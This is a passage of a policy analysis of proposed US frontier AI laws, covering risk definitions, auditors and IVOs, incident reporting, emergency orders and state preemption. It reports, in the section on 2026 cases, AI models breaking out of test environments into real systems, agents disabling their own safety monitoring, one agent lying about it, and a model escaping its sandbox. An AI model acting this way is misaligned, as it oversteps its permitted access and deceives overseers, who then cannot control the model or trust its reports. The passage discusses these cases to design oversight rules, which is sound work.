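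The bill sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss, and some of its terms are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in French after a user had asked for English would qualify. The clause on markets may be too narrow, because the word "and" could mean that an incident has to erode civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once.

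Testers would also struggle to measure some of these harms. An expert can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. But how many jobs a model eliminates depends on its price, how many employers buy it and what those employers do with the savings. The Energy Department could usefully test whether a model can do an accountant's work, but a laboratory test couldn't show the effect on accountants' jobs.

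The loose wording does limited damage because a developer's main duties don't depend on it. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over materials on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would mainly use the list of incidents to decide what to look for. The wording would matter more if the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders relied on the same list, because the government could then suspend a model for answering in the wrong language.

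The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, lists behaviours and abilities that a developer must report, rather than defining a catastrophe. They include a model's attempts to resist shutdown, help with weapons, and the ability to automate AI research, if the developer believes it could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill also covers near misses, in which something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. A developer could thus have to report a dangerous ability without estimating whether it would kill more than 50 people.

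| Text | Minimum harm | What is on the list | Single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Required |
| June draft | Same | Non-public help with the same weapons; the same crimes; evading control | Not required |
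| FRONTIER Act | Same, without lost equity value | As in the June draft, plus cyber weapons | Required |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None | Loss of control; weaponisation; threats to infrastructure; scheming; erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Not required |
| Moran bill | None | Evading oversight; stolen weights; cyber and weapons abilities; automated AI research; near misses | Not required |

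Moran's bill relies on vague phrases such as "serious risks", but officials generally could not use the reports to regulate or penalise the companies that submitted them. They could still act on the reports to prevent harm. A vague definition is easier to accept when it only determines whether a company must file a report. The penalties are heavier under the FRONTIER Act, where a company could lose the use of its best model and someone who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison.

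### Harms that build up slowly

A test based on single incidents can leave out a larger total harm while counting a smaller one. If a model contributed to 40 deaths a month in unrelated cases, it would contribute to 480 in a year and never reach the threshold, while one attack that killed 51 people would. Families of the 480 would reasonably ask why their losses mattered less. Many harms from widely used products are spread across separate cases like this, because millions of people each face a small risk.

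Slow harms are also easy to miss before release. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and two colleagues wrote in a 2025 paper that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks", according to Biometric Update. He wants the government to also collect reports of adverse events to learn how the technology behaves in use. Such reports might reveal a pattern of small frauds long before it amounted to a catastrophe, but the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report only a short list of serious incidents.

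The main reply is that a legal duty has to be clear enough to enforce. A developer needs to know what to test for, an auditor needs to know what to check, and a court reviewing an emergency order needs a standard to judge it against. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan notes that the blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the undefined term "severe risk", so nobody can tell how far they extend.

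The FRONTIER Act is clearer than that, but it leaves "material", "single incident" and "meaningful human oversight" undefined, and no one can calculate before an attack whether it would kill more than 50 people. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice with a difficult step in making a pathogen. If it does, they will reasonably assume that the resulting weapon could kill more than 50. In practice, the list of weapons and crimes will guide developers more than the casualty figure.

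Deleting the words "single incident" would do little for workers or children. The June draft had no single-incident rule, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted when it compared the draft with the state laws. That draft still would not have covered the mass layoffs or the chatbot, since neither involved a listed weapon, a listed crime or a loss of control. Only the fraud case would clearly have been covered, and only if an agent committed the frauds without supervision. To help workers and children, Congress would have to cover new kinds of harm and decide what a developer should do about each one.

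Adding harms such as job losses to this definition could backfire. The Act preempts new state requirements for developers on disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks. If job losses counted as a catastrophic risk, a state could no longer make developers disclose what they know about them. A narrow definition leaves more for the states to regulate, which many critics of the June draft wanted.

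Congress could also address slow harms in other laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported last autumn that a House Democrat had drafted a bill to make it easier for people to sue AI developers. A lawsuit is better suited to one child's injury than a safety framework is, because a court can examine what happened to that child. Some child-safety groups seem willing to accept separate measures. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that called for binding standards on catastrophic risk and listed chatbot rules for children among other measures that deserve attention.

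The fraud case is different because it involves a crime already on the list and enough money to pass the threshold. Congress could cover it by defining a single incident to include related acts that a model carries out under one plan or instruction. Alternatively, an official could decide whether a series of thefts was one incident. Under a terrorism insurance law, the GAO explains, the Treasury Secretary must similarly certify that an incident meets the law's criteria before the government shares insurers' losses. But the Treasury decides after an attack, whereas an AI developer has to know in advance which risks its framework should cover, so a written definition would be more useful.

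### A list that only Congress can change

The Under Secretary's power to raise the coverage thresholds does not extend to the list of harms or its casualty and property thresholds. Inflation would gradually make the $1 billion property threshold easier to reach, but would not affect the casualty threshold. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money.

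New kinds of danger are a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic consider AI that speeds up AI research a serious risk, but the Act doesn't list it. Developers would have to address this risk only if they could foresee the research leading to one of the listed harms, for example by producing a model that evades control. California's law has a similar gap, because its annual review of definitions covers which models and developers count but not what counts as a catastrophic risk. Moran's bill names automated AI research and would let the Commerce Secretary add other abilities and incidents by regulation.

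That flexibility suits a reporting law better than one that lets the government suspend models, because an official who could rewrite the list could also expand his own emergency powers. As a compromise, Congress could let the Under Secretary add to the risks that frameworks must address, but decide for itself which risks could justify an emergency order.

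## What developers must do, and when the government can stop a model

Cedar, a fictional AI laboratory within a large retail group, is a very large developer, so every duty in the FRONTIER Act would apply to it. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, these duties would begin in stages.

| Duty | When it would start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | 1 July 2027 | $1 million a day |
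| Report critical safety incidents | When the reporting channel opens, by 28 December 2027 | $1 million a day |
| Send a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | When the channel opens | $1 million a day |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | By 1 July 2028 | $1 million a day |
| Hire an auditor every year | By 1 July 2028 | $1 million a day |
| Register with the Commerce Department | 1 July 2028 | $10,000 a day |
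| Hire an IVO | A year after the first licence for an IVO with room for a client | $1 million a day |

Hiring an IVO is the only duty without a fixed date. The House of Representatives text sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. If no applicant ever qualified for a licence, Cedar would never have to hire an IVO. If the first licence came on 1 October 2028, Cedar would have until 1 October 2029 to hire one.

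Cedar's group takes in about $60 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine for one violation would cost it about 1.7% of its revenue until it complied. The $10,000 registration fine equals only about 14 seconds of revenue, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opt in to the system could bring cases too.

### The framework, the register and the reports

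Cedar's framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, meaning the levels of ability at which it would treat a model as dangerous, and how it tests models against them. It must also cover how Cedar protects model weights, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Cedar would choose the thresholds itself, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary.

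The bill requires Cedar to publish its framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it. Suppose Cedar promises in the framework that outside testers will check every new model for its ability to help with pathogens before Cedar's own staff may use it. If Cedar skips the test, it breaks federal law. But Cedar could delete the promise without anyone's approval. It would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification, so the public might not hear about a weaker framework until a month after it took effect.

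To register, Cedar would give its addresses, three contacts and information about its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has owned that much in the past five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose parent is, only has to name owners of 50% or more, and most such companies have no owner that large.

Cedar must publish a report on each new model that covers its intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of Cedar's catastrophic-risk assessments. A significant change, such as publishing the weights, requires a new report. Cedar can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies each redaction and sends the Under Secretary the full text. It can also delay publication for a confidential release, for example to an intelligence agency, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report on time.

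These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company's strongest model is often unreleased, so the bill also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the public model reports but not in the summaries, although general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency.

### The audit and the IVO assessment

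Suppose Cedar's framework promises two guards at the data centre that holds its model weights. The yearly auditor would check that there were two guards, while the IVO would assess whether two were enough.

The auditor must be competent, follow "generally accepted" auditing methods and have no financial interest in Cedar, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It does not need a federal licence. Cedar has to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Cedar then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

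An IVO must first give the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests, its methods for keeping up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. Once Cedar hires it, the IVO monitors the company continuously and reports at least every six months. Each report goes to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Cedar cannot ask the IVO to soften it first. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident.

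If the IVO finds Cedar's safeguards inadequate, Cedar has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on the reply. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, Cedar sends its own report to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the IVO's.

None of these steps clearly forces Cedar to fix the problem. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the fines in this part of the Act are for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file reports. Cedar could reply that it disagreed with every recommendation, publish the bad assessment, and carry on. The publicity might hurt Cedar, and an investor or a court in a later lawsuit might take the assessment seriously. But the only strong federal power is an emergency order, which requires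 an imminent catastrophic risk.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants Congress to change this by giving the government tools to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is significant because Fathom is the IVO model's leading advocate, and because independent verification is worth much less if a company can ignore the result.

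### Measuring benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO has to judge whether Cedar achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe.

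Suppose that Cedar's model will produce $20 billion of benefits in a year, and that the only danger is a group using it to make a pathogen that would kill 100,000 people. The IVO might estimate the probability in three steps:

- a 10% chance that a capable group tries during the year
- a 20% chance that the group gets past Cedar's safeguards
- a 5% chance that the model's help turns failure into success.

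Multiplying these gives 0.1%. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the harm would be $1 trillion and the expected loss $1 billion. The model passes easily, even though the calculation implies 100 expected deaths a year.

An IVO can measure the second figure fairly well by paying experts to attack the safeguards. It can learn something about the third by testing whether novices do better with the model's help. But it has little basis for estimating the first, which depends on the plans of people it knows nothing about. If the true chance of an attempt is between 1% and 50%, the expected loss is between $100 million and $5 billion.

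The size of the catastrophe matters even more. If the pathogen could kill 10 million people, the expected loss at the original probability would be $100 billion, and the same model would fail. Two competent IVOs could therefore run identical tests and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different death tolls.

Benefits are also hard to measure. Most of them may come from uses nobody has thought of yet, and the company selling the model will usually have the best data and a reason to be optimistic. The bill also sets no baseline for measuring them. If Cedar's older, safer model already provides $19.5 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $500 million, which is less than its $1 billion expected loss. Whether it passes then depends on whether the IVO counts the total benefit or only the improvement.

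Another flaw, which better data would not fix, is that the standard does not require worthwhile safeguards if a model passes without them. Suppose Cedar could spend $50 million on stronger safeguards that would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $500 million. Because its model already passes, Cedar does not have to buy them. The standard also lets Cedar leave more avoidable risk in place if the model is more useful.

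A duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, handles this case better. Courts applying one often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, which here are $50 million and $500 million. Congress could combine the two tests by requiring that a model's benefits outweigh its risks and that its developer adopt any further safeguard clearly worth its cost.

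### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

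Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise developers would have a reason not to run such tests.

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation.

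The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but gets no general power to demand documents or question staff. An extra IVO assessment could partly fill this gap for a very large developer, but with smaller developers the government would mostly have to rely on what the company chose to report.

The public would learn much less, because incident reports are confidential and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised totals. A statement in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls OpenAI's July sandbox escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the government would hear about such an escape, but the developer could keep it from everyone else, including other companies with the same weakness.

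### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

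On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and all the models had exceeded its compute threshold, its four triggers would have applied roughly as follows.

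| Trigger | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Loss of control | Arguable | Arguable |
| Deception to defeat controls | No concealment found | Possible for the agent that lied, unlikely for the other |

Anthropic's duty to report would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The models attacked systems that Anthropic never meant them to touch, which sounds like a loss of control. But they were carrying out the kind of task Anthropic had given them, through a connection its staff had left open. If the term covers only a model that its developer cannot stop, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

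OpenAI's case, in which an agent weakened monitoring and then lied about it, is closer to the deception trigger. But the trigger requires deception "to subvert" controls, and this agent apparently lied only afterwards. The lie might still qualify if it kept the monitoring weak for longer. OpenAI would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard without knowing what caused the behaviour. The other agent seems to have misread its instructions and deceived nobody, so only the loss-of-control trigger could apply.

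Both companies disclosed these events though no federal law required it. A more secretive developer, the kind for which the bill's reporting rules matter most, could use the same ambiguities to stay silent. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", and the bill's list of rules to write doesn't include a definition of loss of control, so Congress should define the term itself. The definition could cover any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission or disables its developer's monitoring, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. That would include all the cases above without requiring a report each time a chatbot ignores an instruction.

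The bill also does little to stop models from escaping their test environments. A framework must explain how the developer stops people from stealing or altering the model's weights, but the bill doesn't specifically mention containment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six sponsors, wanted to add language on it after OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In Anthropic's tests, even a simple rule that someone must verify the network connections before a hacking exercise might have been enough to prevent escapes.

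### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction could cut off just one group of users, forbid one kind of use, or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

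If the Secretary suspends Cedar's model on day 0, Cedar has 10 days to request a hearing. If it requests one on day 2, the Secretary must decide by day 32 and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires seven days after the decision, on day 39 at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. If Cedar waits until day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the 45-day limit.

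A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Cedar can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the risk is no longer imminent.

After a final order, Cedar could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge would decide whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous. Cedar could win by showing that the Secretary had ignored important evidence, but would probably lose if experts merely disagreed.

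Violating an order would cost Cedar up to $10 million a day, about 17% of its group's revenue. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also bind affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped Cedar evade it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's outputs. So Cedar could not release a smaller model distilled from the suspended one, even if the smaller model was below the compute threshold.

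The bill gives the Secretary an incentive, perhaps unintended, not to publish methods for judging such risks. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for it to apply. It would be better to require an assessment in every case and let the Secretary choose the method when no published one fits.

### The only federal route

Under the Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken wholly or substantially for that reason. No other law would authorise such an action unless it expressly mentioned this part of the Act.

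The clause would limit improvised measures like the export-control action against Anthropic's models in June. It would give the developer a written reason, a hearing and a time limit, none of which a surprise order guarantees. But it applies only when the government's reason is an imminent catastrophe, so, oddly, officials would face fewer limits when they cite a less serious danger. An official who restricted a model to keep technology out of foreign hands could argue that the clause did not apply, and a court would then have to determine the government's real reason.

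It could also slow down an emergency response. If an escaped model were attacking hospitals and the FBI wanted to order its developer to shut it down, the FBI would, under a literal reading, need an order from the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could act quickly, without notice, but only if someone had the evidence ready and the department responded promptly. The bill sets no procedure for other agencies to request an order. An exception that let law enforcement act for 24 or 48 hours while the Secretary decided would reduce the danger and keep the rest of the clause.

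### Other ways to check or stop a model

The Senate draft would back up its duty of care by letting the government block the release of a model it deemed unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) attributed these details to Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source, and reported that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Senator Amy Klobuchar also wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

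Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department's testers could demand developers' code, training data, model weights and details of the model's architecture, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. That is deeper access than most outside testers get, though every extra copy of the weights gives spies another chance to steal them. The department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the plan's options could include "potential nationalization", according to Biometric Update.

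Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point framework on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set safety standards, and that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. This is tougher than the FRONTIER Act, under which Cedar could release a model while its IVO was still examining it. It is also tougher than Cantwell's earlier position. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary standards earlier in the year.

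A committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside organisations might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division makes sense because only the first kind of test needs much classified knowledge. But Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, and the aide said later talks would settle how to enforce it.

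Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear and biological safety. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, just as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would only have to decide which level a model belonged to and whether its developer had the matching safeguards, without weighing benefits against risks as under the FRONTIER Act. Defining the levels would be difficult, especially for loss of control, and the proposal allows only six months to do it.

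Trahan returned to the FRONTIER Act in November with revisions that include corrective orders, near-miss reporting and assigned evaluators.

| Proposal | Main duty | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Auditor and IVO hired by the developer | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Senate draft | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Unsettled; Klobuchar wants government experts involved | Government could block a release; developer could go to court |
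| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in testing and hand over materials | Energy Department | Fines for refusing; further powers left to Congress |
| Cantwell's framework | Meet NIST standards; disclose risks and incidents | Government, outside testers and independent auditors | No release before a successful audit; penalties undecided |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards that match a hazard level | Examiners inside the company | Promises consequences for hiding known risks |
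| Trahan's November revisions | Adds near-miss reporting | Assigned evaluators | Adds corrective orders |

The proposals disagree most about timing. Cantwell would require proof of safety before release, while the FRONTIER Act would let the company release the model and give the government a way to intervene later. A check before release offers more protection against irreversible harms, such as the publication of dangerous weights. But it would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, and a shortage of auditors would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

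### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would choose and pay both its auditor and its IVO. As under the Illinois law, this would give them a reason to be lenient. The pressure on IVOs would be unusually strong because there may be only about five very large developers. An IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income over one harsh report.

The bill requires IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their sources of funding. The Under Secretary sees their findings at the same time as the client. An IVO can also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Fathom argues that this makes IVOs accountable for real-world results and gives them a reason to improve their methods.

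That argument would be more convincing if poor assessments were exposed quickly, as when a restaurant inspector passes dirty kitchens and customers get sick. Because catastrophes are rare, an IVO could approve weak safeguards for ten years without one occurring, and win clients from stricter rivals the whole time. The Under Secretary would have to repeat assessments to detect poor work, and the bill does not provide the staff or money to do so.

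A licensed IVO, even a careless one, would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and a plaintiff would need "clear and convincing evidence" of that. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly mislead the government in their reports but sets no fine for doing so. Without the immunity there might be no IVOs, since few insurers would cover a small firm against a $500 billion disaster. But Congress could instead limit an IVO's liability to a multiple of its fees, so that carelessness would still cost it money.

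Assigning evaluators would address the payment problem more directly. If the government chose the IVO and developers paid into a common fund, an IVO could not lose a client by being strict. Its examiners might still go easy on developers they hoped to work for later, so the rules would also need a waiting period before examiners could take those jobs.

Neither arrangement increases the number of people qualified to do the assessments. The Act would require the GAO to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out. But if the GAO found a shortage, very large developers could go without an IVO until Congress acted. A better fallback would be for government staff to do the assessments whenever no licensed IVO was available. Khan made a similar suggestion about the OpenAI blueprint, that government staff could assess the few frontier labs directly.

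### Too little power to stop a model, or too much

The government would have few options between reading a bad report and suspending a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have IVOs. If a smaller company files an alarming incident report, the Under Secretary has no duty to forward it to the Secretary, and the Secretary has no duty to act on it. An official who thought Cedar's safeguards were poor but saw no immediate danger could do little more than order another assessment.

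The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the scope of the emergency power depends on how that phrase is read. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a "present" one could be any such chance that exists today, even if the harm is years away. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model that might help someone make a weapon. Under the narrower and more natural reading, the harm itself must be close, and the Secretary might have to wait until it was nearly too late to prevent it. The sponsors could settle this by stating that the harm must be likely to occur within a set period, or before ordinary measures could prevent it.

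The limits on court review are more worrying because they could let a Secretary punish a company for political reasons. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary suspended Cedar's model for 45 days and then let the order expire, no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified it. If the model brought in $4 billion a year, Cedar would lose about $490 million. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts and would have to send Congress a copy within three days, but would not have to publish it.

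Congress could allow earlier review without exposing the public to the danger, because a judge could hear an urgent challenge within a week or two while the order stayed in force. Corrective orders would reduce the need for suspensions. If an IVO found that Cedar's safeguards against pathogen misuse were weak, the government could give the company 60 days to strengthen them, fine it daily if it missed the deadline, and let the model's other users keep using it.

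## What happens to state AI laws

A federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A bill usually addresses such preemption in a separate clause, which can cover much more or much less than the bill's federal duties.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act reserved its main safety duties for large frontier developers, but its preemption clause covered the development of "any" AI model. If a firm with 30 employees trained a small model to screen job applicants, the draft would have given the firm no frontier safety duties, but it would still have stopped states from making rules specifically about how the firm built its model.

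### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to displace state AI laws without setting any federal standards. Their moratorium, part of a large budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. States could still have passed laws that made AI easier to develop or use, and enforced general laws that do not single out AI, such as those against fraud. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced the other state laws with "essentially nothing".

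The moratorium was originally set to last ten years, and a compromise cut it to five. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Because the moratorium offered nothing in return, the vote is little evidence of how senators would vote on preemption that came with federal safety rules.

Supporters of federal preemption soon looked for another bill to attach it to. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* recommended the annual defence bill and warned of "even more confusing and costly regulations in 2026" if Congress did nothing. As of early December 2026, Congress had not broadly preempted state AI laws.

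### Laws on developing a model

The June draft would have displaced fewer laws than the moratorium, and it offered federal duties for frontier AI in return. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft exempted general laws, common-law remedies (such as suing a company for negligence), and rules that apply once a model is available for others to use. The federal duties would have expired with the preemption unless Congress renewed them.

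No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock looked at how courts had treated similar wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law prevented states from setting their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that it preempted the sales ban because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Bullock expects judges to treat AI laws the same way, so that a state could not save a rule about training models by rewriting it as a rule about selling them.

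On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced several laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Bullock's list includes California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a stricter law on algorithmic bias. It also includes a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing an AI system in order to produce child sexual abuse material.

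Trahan's office agreed about AB 2013 and added part of a California law on watermarking AI content, Roll Call reported. The office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The practical difference was that developers would have had federal duties similar to those in the frontier laws but none similar to those in AB 2013. The closest provision was a pilot programme to design a template for documenting models and their data, but it would not have required anyone to fill in the template.

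In a June release on Capitol Releases, Trahan argued that serious governance concentrates oversight on the frontier and elevates the strongest state provisions. That fairly described the draft's outside checks, because none of the three states licenses its auditors. It was less accurate about incident reports, because the draft used California's deadline, the longest of the three. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft also left out a requirement in California and Illinois that frontier developers give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

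### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

The July bill lists the subjects that states would lose. Under the text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and assessments of how developers manage those risks
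- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over the AI that their own agencies buy.

The bill does not define "new", so it is unclear what would happen to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the word refers to duties that a state creates after the Act passes, all three laws would survive, but the other 47 states could not copy them. If it refers to duties that go beyond the federal ones, states could keep enforcing any duty that matched federal law. The sponsors seem to have meant neither. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at. But King, who supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws".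 The sponsors could resolve this by deleting the word or by naming the laws they want to displace.

The list covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but not how safe a model has to be, so a state could arguably still require developers to be able to shut a model down completely, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. It could not require an outside auditor to check that the shutdown worked. A developer would probably argue that the shutdown requirement obstructs the federal scheme, since courts sometimes find preemption even where a statute doesn't mention it. The bill's limits on emergency action would not help the developer much, because they apply only to federal officials.

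State whistleblower protections would probably survive as well, because they concern how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses. That matters more now that the sponsors have dropped the federal protections, since an engineer in California, for example, could still rely on SB 53.

The clause's section on incidents is broader than the federal duties. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. If a small company distilled a model that stayed below the federal threshold and someone stole the weights, the company would have no federal duty to report the theft, and a state could not impose one. A state might also be unable to require developers to report cases in which a chatbot had harmed an adult. The section's heading refers to "frontier AI", but courts give more weight to a provision's text than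 to its heading. The sponsors could avoid the problem by limiting the section to frontier models.

The preemption would take effect immediately and has no expiry date, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework. If the clause displaces SB 53, they could go that year without any state or federal legal duty to have one. The research institute AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would prevent this gap.

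State attorneys general could still sue, but mainly to enforce the federal rules. Under the section on IVOs, a state must normally notify the US Attorney General before it sues. If the US Attorney General then brings a case over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. The state's case can restart if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply.

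### A federal floor, and the Senate's proposals

A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act, another frontier proposal, both take this approach. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a section-by-section summary on 19 November with the full text to follow, so the wording of the floor could still change.

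The wording of a federal floor matters because it is not always obvious which of two laws is stricter. If federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours and a state requires one within 24, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 24. If the state instead allows 15 days but covers twice as many kinds of incident, its law is weaker on timing and stronger on coverage. A good floor would require comparing the laws duty by duty, so the developer would report the federal incidents within 72 hours and the additional state incidents within 15 days. A floor that preserved only state laws that were stronger overall would leave a judge to decide whether covering more incidents makes up for a later deadline.

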